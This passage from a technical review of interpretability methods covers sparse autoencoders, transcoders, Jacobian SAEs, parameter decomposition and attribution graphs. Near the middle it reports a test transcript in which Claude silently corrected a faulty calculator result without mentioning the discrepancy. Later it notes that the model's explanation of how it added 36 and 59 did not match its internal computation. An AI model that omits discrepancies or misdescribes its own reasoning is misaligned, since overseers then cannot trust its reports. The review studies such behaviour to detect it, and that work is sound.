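A third version let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) It nearly matched full training, with an explained variance of 0.79 and an average description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. It did as well or better on editing.

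The directions that Korznikov and colleagues describe as near-random can still change enough in training to capture a good deal about a feature. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. The result shows that many different dictionaries score well, which fits the differences between training runs, but it doesn't show that learning is unnecessary. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

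### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weights. In others they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else, or used the model as it was before training. They trained top-k SAEs with 32 active features on each version and scored the descriptions of 100 features from each SAE.

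The scores were often similar for the trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. The random networks had learned nothing about language, so a high score can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. As a control, the researchers gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that interpretable features may come from the text itself. A random network still turns the same token into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word "dog" even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues propose that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or even strengthen. On this view, the SAE describes a random network's activations correctly, but a high description score isn't evidence of learned computation.

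Their results also include evidence in favour of SAEs. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, most features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. Trained and random networks therefore produce different features, but the usual scores don't measure the difference.

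Other experiments found clearer gaps between trained and random networks. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that play chess and found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts may not be sparse in the input the way words are, so a random network has less structure to pass on. Bricken and colleagues also found that description scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

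### Practical tests

If SAE features are the right units for describing a model, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting a known concept. The usual alternative to SAE features for this task is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations.

Chanin and colleagues compared SAE features with probes at identifying the first letter of a word. For each letter, they took the SAE feature whose direction was closest to the probe's. None of the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B matched the probe's average performance at any layer. SAEs with few active features tended to miss words that began with the letter, while those with many tended to flag words that didn't. The best number of active features was about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it varied by letter.

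Korznikov and colleagues list further negative results from 2025. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and separately Wu and colleagues, found that SAEs underperformed on practical applications. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs generalised poorly across tasks.

Tests of this kind favour the probe in one respect, because someone has already chosen the concept and labelled the examples. An SAE needs no labels, so it could reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. For this use, it is fairer to compare SAEs with other exploratory methods than with probes. Early SAEs on small transformers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and later ones extracted features from much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

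*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a small test in which an automated investigator read six transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. In one transcript, a faulty calculator returned 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The investigator could inspect activations using SAE features, the J-lens, or natural language autoencoders, which are trained models that describe an activation in sentences.

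The investigator did modestly better with the J-lens than with SAE features on four claims, and worse on one. Gurnee and colleagues note that the correct answers came from earlier work with natural language autoencoders, so methods that agree with those autoencoders score higher. The test used so few transcripts that it is only weak evidence that the J-lens is better at finding hidden behaviour. The J-lens is, however, much simpler to compute.

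### SAE features and J-space

In the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues used SAEs to examine what the Jacobian lens leaves out. They applied the lens to each SAE feature's direction and used excess kurtosis to measure whether a few words scored far above the rest. This statistic is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are extreme. A feature with high excess kurtosis lies mostly along a small number of J-lens vectors.

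Features that simply trigger the next word also have high values. A feature counted as one of these if, on the texts where it was most active, the actual next token was among its ten highest-scoring words more than 10 per cent of the time. Without these features, the share of features aligned with J-space peaked at about 15 per cent of the dictionary.

| Feature | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Numerical limits and ranges | 20.9 |
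| First digit of a page range in an academic citation | 0.5 |
| Loop variable in code that counts down | 0.3 |
| Section headings in academic papers | 0.3 |

The first feature's top words were forms of "limit" in several languages. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model wasn't about to write "limit". The other three are typical of features outside J-space, which mostly track syntax and text layout. Their top words were unrelated to what the features appeared to represent.

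The 15 per cent figure depends on the kurtosis threshold and on the dictionary. If a larger SAE split its bookkeeping features more finely than its conceptual ones, the share would fall without any change in the model. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a single SAE feature may mix content from inside and outside J-space. The difference in kind between the two groups is therefore more informative than the exact percentage.

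SAE features may represent some concepts better than J-lens vectors do. In the early middle layers, MLP blocks amplified the 1 per cent of SAE features most aligned with J-space more strongly than they amplified the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features are closer to the directions the model uses because they don't have to correspond to a single token.

### A description of a state

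To measure that amplification, the researchers had to send each direction through the model's own weights. They couldn't have measured it from the SAE alone, because standard SAE training uses only the activations at one layer, not what later layers do with them.

The two-input network outputs h₁ + h₂, the sum of its two hidden neurons. Suppose a second network has the same hidden layer but outputs h₁ − h₂. An SAE trained on the hidden layer would learn the same features and assign the same coefficients in both networks. Yet raising h₂ raises the output of the first network and lowers the output of the second. This difference is missing from the SAE but appears in the Jacobian from the hidden layer to the output, which is (1, 1) in the first network and (1, −1) in the second.

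## Can the connections between features be made sparse too?

Researchers can rewrite a layer's Jacobian in terms of SAE features, so that each entry relates one feature before the layer to one feature after it. This replaces arbitrary coordinates with directions that people can often name. But it doesn't reduce the number of connections, and a feature that depends on thousands of others is hard to explain even if they all have clear labels.

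### A Jacobian between features

Suppose one SAE describes an MLP layer's inputs and another describes its outputs. The input SAE's decoder converts a small change in a feature's coefficient into a change in the activation. The layer's Jacobian gives the resulting change in the output, and the output SAE's encoder converts that into changes in the output features. For the features that are active, the chain rule gives

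J_features = W_enc(output) · J_layer · W_dec(input)

Even a simple layer can produce dense connections. Suppose a layer returns an activation of two numbers unchanged, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix. The input features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output has two candidate dictionaries. In each SAE, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder.

| Output features | Jacobian between features, row by row | Non-zero entries | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
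|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation (1, 2) perfectly from two active features, with coefficients 1 and 2 for the first dictionary and 2 and 1 for the second. Training an SAE only to reconstruct the output does not favor the first dictionary, which gives half as many connections.

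Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (*SCALAR*, 2025) attribute some of the connections between real SAEs to mismatches of this kind, which feature splitting and absorption can both cause. For example, if only the output SAE splits "math" into "algebra" and "geometry", one concept that passes through the layer unchanged appears as two connections.

### Training two dictionaries together

Farnik and colleagues designed Jacobian SAEs to favour dictionaries with few connections. They train two top-k SAEs at the same time, one on an MLP layer's inputs x and one on its outputs y, to minimise

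error(x) + error(y) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty on the Jacobian between features, where k is the number of active features in each SAE and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the example above, this penalty is lower for the first dictionary, because the entries of its Jacobian add up to 2 instead of 2.8. A penalty on the squared entries would be the same for both.

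The researchers also keep every feature's direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without removing any connections, by shrinking the output coefficients and lengthening the output directions to compensate.

The main obstacle is size. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian for one token has about a billion entries. But if k is 32, only 32 features on each side are active, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token. To make all the other entries exactly zero, Farnik and colleagues apply the top-k rule to the input coefficients a second time. This leaves the coefficients unchanged but sets the derivative with respect to every inactive feature to zero. The Jacobian therefore does not show what would happen if an inactive input feature became active.

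Standard software would still need 32 backward passes to find the remaining entries. For MLP layers like those in GPT-2, Farnik and colleagues derived a direct formula:

J_active = (W_enc W₂) · D · (W₁ W_dec)

W₁ and W₂ are the layer's weight matrices, D holds the slopes of its neurons, and the encoder and decoder matrices include only the active features. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes. One ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so two would take about 66, which means the penalty added only about 9 per cent to the training time.

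### Results on Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. Increasing λ made the Jacobian sparser but the reconstructions worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. In Pythia-410M, a λ of about 0.5 gave a much sparser Jacobian than ordinary SAEs did. When reconstructions replaced the activations, the model's predictions were only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs.

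The penalty mostly concentrated the Jacobian in fewer entries, though it also shrank the entries slightly. If it had only shrunk every entry by the same factor, the pattern would have stayed as dense as before. To distinguish these effects, the researchers compared several norms of the Jacobian, some of which depend mostly on the few largest entries.

Automated descriptions of the features scored about as well as for ordinary SAEs. That is weak evidence, because Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can also score well. The comparison with randomly re-initialised networks is more informative. The Jacobians were substantially sparser in the trained networks, and the penalty made a larger relative difference there. Sparse connections therefore seem to reflect something the model learned.

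The individual connections are harder to interpret. In one of the strongest connections in Pythia-410M, the input and output features were both active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction. This shows that the layer responds to negative contractions, but since the two features appear to represent the same thing, the connection reveals little about what the layer computes. Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs generally interpretable, but they describe interpreting them properly as a subtle problem and leave it to future work.

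### Does the derivative predict a larger change?

A near-zero entry could hide a connection that matters only for larger changes. To test for this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from the coefficient of one input feature at a time (the median coefficient was 2.5). For 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs of active features in Pythia-410M, the size of the derivative closely matched the size of the change in the output feature.

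They also traced how the output feature varied across the input feature's whole range. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, the relationship was a straight line for 88 per cent. For another 10 per cent it was a straight line with a jump where the output feature switched on or off, and the remaining 2 per cent had some other shape.

The jumps explain most of the failures. In these cases the derivative was close to zero, but subtracting 1 moved the input feature past the jump and turned the output feature off. The top-k rule can cause this. If an output feature's coefficient drops from 3 to 2.9 and is no longer among the 32 largest, the rule sets it to zero. The derivative predicts a fall of 0.1, but the actual fall is 3. Such failures are rare, but they affect whether a feature is active, which is often what people want to explain.

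The test also changed only one feature at a time, so it doesn't show that the layer is linear when several features change together. For example, the product u × v is linear in u when v is fixed, and in v when u is fixed, so it would pass the test. But if u = 2 and v = 3 both rise by 1, the product rises by 6, while the derivatives predict 5.

It also does not show that a connection has the same strength in every context. Across 10,000 passages of web text, the median connection in Pythia-410M had an average size of about 0.00068, and the median standard deviation was about 0.00026. These figures are rough because the median pair of features was active together only six times.

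Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse computation implies a sparse Jacobian, but a Jacobian can be sparse even when the computation isn't. For example, in the two-input network at (3, 1), the second hidden neuron's row is (0, 0), even though the neuron depends on both inputs. Their method also covers only one MLP layer at a time, and their formula applies to the type of MLP used in GPT-2. Most recent language models use gated designs such as SwiGLU, though the researchers expect that extending the method to these would be fairly easy.

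### A test by another group

Fillingham and colleagues compared Jacobian SAEs with ordinary top-k SAEs on a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They ranked the connections between two SAEs using integrated gradients, removed the weaker ones in stages, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score means fewer connections are enough to preserve the model's behaviour.

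Jacobian SAEs' total score across the MLP layers was 8.5 per cent better. They improved the score by 24.5 per cent in the second layer and 9.6 per cent in the third, but made it 14 per cent worse in the last. They also did much worse in the first layer, where the scores were very small and the researchers suspect they had set λ badly. This modest gain overall suggests that a sparser Jacobian doesn't always let researchers discard many more connections, at least in a very small model. The method also failed to train effectively across whole transformer blocks, which include attention.

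Fillingham and colleagues propose Staircase SAEs as an alternative. Each layer's dictionary contains all the features from earlier layers plus some new ones, so a concept that passes through unchanged can keep the same feature. Across whole transformer blocks, the score relative to the number of possible connections improved by 63 per cent, but the total score worsened by 29 per cent. Neither measure is entirely fair, because unused features can improve the relative score and the total score can favour small dictionaries with dense connections. Since Staircase dictionaries are larger by design, it is unclear how much simpler they make the connections. In GPT-2 Small, the relative score improved by 39 per cent, and human raters found the features about as interpretable as ordinary ones.

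### Replacing the layer with a transcoder

A transcoder is a wider, sparser replacement for an MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it the same encoder and decoder formulas as an SAE with ReLU, but train it to minimise a different loss:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

Training pushes the transcoder's output, TC(x), towards the MLP layer's output rather than towards a copy of the input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to that activity.

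This design makes it possible to calculate a fixed weight between features in different layers. An earlier feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, and a later feature takes the inner product of the stream with its own encoder vector. Leaving normalisation aside, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one at the same token is

(activation of earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · later feature's encoder vector)

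If the earlier feature's decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the later feature's encoder vector is (0.5, 1), the weight between them is the dot product, 1.1. On a token where the earlier feature has an activation of 2, it adds 2.2 to the later feature's input. The weight is the same for every prompt, so this contribution varies only with the earlier feature's activation.

The weight of 1.1 is also a derivative, but it is constant. In a transcoder, the nonlinear step is inside each feature, so the direct path from one feature to the next is linear. With Jacobian SAEs, the MLP's neurons lie between the two sets of features, and the neurons' slopes change with the input.

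| | Jacobian SAEs | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| What training produces | Two dictionaries, one on each side of an MLP layer | A replacement for the MLP layer |
| What becomes sparse | Active features and the connections between them | Active features inside the replacement |
| Original layer still part of the calculation | Yes | No |
| Strength of a connection | Changes with the input | A fixed weight times the earlier feature's activation |

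Dunefsky and colleagues use surnames to explain why fixed weights are useful. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it on another prompt. The fixed weights cover every pair of features at once. A similar calculation with the token embeddings gives each vocabulary token's direct effect on a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

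A connection can have a large weight and still not matter in practice, because the two features may never be active in the same text. The later feature also has a threshold, so a contribution of 2.2 may not be enough to activate it.

### Testing transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For a given number of active features, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder damaged the model's predictions no more than using an SAE on the layer's output, and sometimes less. The comparison may favour transcoders, because the researchers chose the learning rate for transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features to be interpretable.

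In a harder test, they tried to work out what a feature represents without seeing any text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, they traced the strongest contributions on a hidden passage back to features in the first layer, then identified those features by how vocabulary tokens affect them. They found a semicolon at the current token, preceded by an opening bracket, a surname and a year, and guessed that the feature detects semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text that most activates the feature, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

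They also studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. When they kept fewer than 24 units in a late MLP layer, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of original neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the scores of all year tokens about equally. Even without that feature, the transcoder did not fully match the original layer.

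### What imitation can get wrong

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs without computing them in the same way. Suppose we train one to imitate the two-input network, using only inputs where x₁ > x₂. A single feature, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), would match the network perfectly on those inputs and be very sparse. But at (1, 3) it would give 0, while the network gives 2.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this criticism in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A transcoder has a different form from the layer it imitates, so its features are hard to relate to the model's weights. This makes it hard to know which weights to edit to get a particular change, or to predict how the model will behave on data unlike the transcoder's training data.

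Transcoders also leave attention layers as they are. Dunefsky and colleagues can trace a feature's effect through an attention head from one token to another, but they treat the attention weights as fixed. Later researchers have still applied transcoders outside language, for example to biological models in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025).

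### Training a model with few weights

Another option is to make the model sparse from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

This would set most of the entries in a layer's Jacobian to zero. In an MLP layer with 4,096 stream coordinates and 16,384 neurons, each neuron would read from about four coordinates and write to about four. The neurons could then make at most about 262,000 of the Jacobian's 16.8 million entries non-zero, or less than 2 per cent. The coordinates would also no longer be arbitrary, because rotating the stream would turn most of the zero weights into non-zero ones.

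Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

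The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that marks an opening quotation mark and another whose sign shows whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might be able to find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

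One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the circuit works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. As predicted, the whole model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

The main drawback of sparse models is the compute they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and they found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

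To study ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, using learned maps called bridges to translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark in place of a double one. A second change, involving colons in code, had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results on a four-layer model, and they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

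A later study of OpenAI's model and others, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), concludes that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition looks for sparse structure in the weights of a model that already exists. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

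W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each component measures how much of the direction v_c is in its input, then writes a proportional amount of u_c to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes this as a read–write mechanism. Unlike a singular value decomposition, parameter decomposition can use directions that aren't at right angles and more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

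The aim is to find components such that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier method used gradients to estimate which components were important. Gradients can miss components that matter, so later versions train a separate network to predict how far each component can be reduced without changing the output. They test those predictions by running the model with many combinations of the supposedly unimportant components partly or fully removed.

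The combinations matter because components can cancel. If one component raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so both count as important under this rule. Bushnaq and colleagues make the check stricter by searching for the removals that do the most damage.

They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found that it used about 10,000 components, with an average of 205 important at each token position. The table gives the model's prediction loss with different sets of components. The last column gives the fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

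| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important components reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important components raises the loss by 0.23, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about a fifth. The decomposition also fails when a search for damaging removals runs for long enough. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions were unusable. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but the result shows that some combinations of components labelled unimportant have large effects.

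They also replaced all four MLP layers at once with either their components or transcoders. With the same number of active parts, the components preserved the model's predictions better. However, they had trained the components to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When both methods were trained on the same objective, the components had no clear advantage, though they performed more consistently when tested on a different objective.

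Parameter decomposition has one clear advantage over Jacobian SAEs and transcoders because it applies to attention layers as well as MLPs. Many of the attention components that Bushnaq and colleagues found span several heads, so examining one head at a time would have split them up. But the model they decomposed is about a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody has yet shown that the method gives equally readable components in a model that large.

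## How do attribution graphs summarise the computation on a single prompt?

Transcoder features have fixed weights between every pair, but only a tiny fraction of those pairs affect any one answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of the connections that matter on a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features that were active on that prompt, and its edges are estimates of how much each node contributed to later ones. A reader can follow the edges from the words of the prompt to the model's next token.

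### Sparse feature circuits

Attribution graphs grew out of earlier work with SAEs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M. They treated the features as steps in the model's computation and added back each SAE's reconstruction error to keep the activations exact. These errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Each feature at each token position is a node, and so is each error.

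Marks and colleagues looked for the nodes that matter using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They estimated how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if one node took its value from the other prompt. Attribution patching gave good estimates except in the earliest layers, where its estimates were too low, so they used integrated gradients with 10 points. They estimated the effects of edges in a similar way and discarded the nodes and edges with small effects.

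On four types of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favours features because the "neurons" included coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary, and because an error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector. The circuits also relied on content that nobody could label, since they performed much worse when the researchers removed the error nodes for the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes that circuits made of neurons have to be large.

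Small circuits can also leave out a lot. For one type of sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers set a high threshold so that the circuit would have few enough nodes to label by hand. It had 86 nodes and recovered only 21 per cent of the model's performance.

The labels were still useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Its circuit had 67 features, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. The classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to the chance level of 50 per cent.

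### Cross-layer transcoders

In a sparse feature circuit, the effect of one feature on another passes through the model's nonlinear MLP layers, so each edge is a local estimate. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this at Anthropic by replacing the MLP layers with transcoders. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

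a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, with k running from 1 to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the feature activations and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of the layer's MLP output. Training minimises the squared error across all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

| Model | Features in largest transcoder | Average active per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
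|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in a graph because each feature can write to several layers. Models often strengthen the same signal over successive layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new feature at each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another across layers, which the shorter graph hides if the original model does it too.

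Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP layer with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

Replacing every layer is also difficult outside language models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision model worked almost normally when transcoders replaced only its late MLP layers, but deteriorated when they replaced every MLP layer at every position. Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders did about equally well. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. The pictures kept their overall composition and style, but textures,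 small objects and sharp edges changed.

### Building the graph

A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time can't be used to explain the original's answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt that matches the original exactly. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold each feature must pass.

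The graph for a prompt has nodes for its token embeddings, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the most likely output tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ e_tᵀ J_ℓ d_(s,ℓ)

where a_s is the source's activation, d_(s,ℓ) is the vector that it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum covers the layers from the source up to the one before the target. J_ℓ is a Jacobian of the original model from the source's token and layer ℓ to the target's token and layer. Like Golden's detached Jacobian, it holds attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed. It also blocks every path through an MLP layer, because the features have taken over that part of the computation.

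Suppose a source feature at one token has an activation of 2 and writes the vector (1, 0). An attention head gives that token a weight of 0.75, turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and moves it to a later token. A target feature there has the encoder vector (0.5, 1), whose dot product with (0, 1) is 1. Ignoring normalisation, the edge weight is 2 × 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. The target feature's total input, before its threshold, is the sum of the weights of all the edges that lead to it.

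### Why an exact sum can mislead

The sum is exact for the local replacement model, but the original model may work differently. For the transcoder that learned only half of the two-input network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the error node at (1, 3) supplies the whole output of 2, so the graph's contributions sum correctly without showing how the inputs produced the output. If x₂ then rises to 4, the network outputs 3, but the local replacement model still outputs 2 because its error node is a constant.

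Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the two models work the same way by making the same change to both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. A graph's long paths are therefore less reliable than its short ones.

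### Making the graph small enough to read

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose a feature for Texas directly supplies 10 per cent of the input to the answer "Austin". It also supplies 40 per cent of the input to another feature, which supplies 50 per cent of the input to the answer. If there are no other paths, the Texas feature's influence is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3.

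By default, the method keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. The table shows the results of different thresholds on one prompt. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from retained features and tokens, with more weight on influential nodes.

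| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Because they use absolute values, these scores count two paths as influential even if their effects cancel.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group those with similar roles into supernodes. In one example, they prompted the 18-layer model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three of the active features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial "D" mattered for this prompt, so the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode.

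### A worked case, 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To label the features precisely, they plotted each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds only to the last digit of one number shows up as regular stripes.

The graph has two main routes to the answer. One starts from features for the approximate size of each number, which lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. The other starts from features for the last digits, which lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. The answer, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

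The researchers call the features in the middle of each route lookup table features. One can prove that some intermediate step of this kind is necessary. With attention fixed, a feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for both pairs on the left. If both pass the threshold, at least one pair on the right must pass it too, although those pairs sum to 4 and 6. A feature that reads the two numbers directly therefore can't detect their sum in general.

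To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of one supernode at a time in the original model. Reversing the features for either last digit weakened every later step on the last-digit route but left the approximate route mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the approximate route but left the last-digit route mostly intact. These results support the claim that the two routes are largely separate.

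The effects on the answer were less predictable. With the features for "ends in 6" reversed, the model confidently answered 98, which would fit a calculation that used 9 + 9 for the last digit. But with the features for "ends in 9" reversed, the same logic would give 92, and the model answered 91. Reversing the lookup table feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over about five numbers.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the same lookup table feature was active in very different texts. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, another sum of numbers ending in 9 and 6. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. But when the researchers asked the model how it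 had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

### Two steps and a shortcut

The same paper examined the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas features to Texas features and then to features that promote "Austin". It also has direct edges from Dallas to the answer, which suggests the model combines two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

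Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged, but the model no longer named a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Changes in the model's answers are stronger evidence for the graph than changes in its features. The experiments held attention patterns fixed and overwrote MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. Under those conditions, one feature's direct effect on another is almost certain to match the graph, because both come from the same transcoder vectors. Only later effects can seriously contradict the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to change a feature by more than switching it off, and they typically chose the layer range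 that gave the largest effect. So their experiments are a better test of whether a connection exists than of how strong it is.

### How complete and reliable are the graphs?

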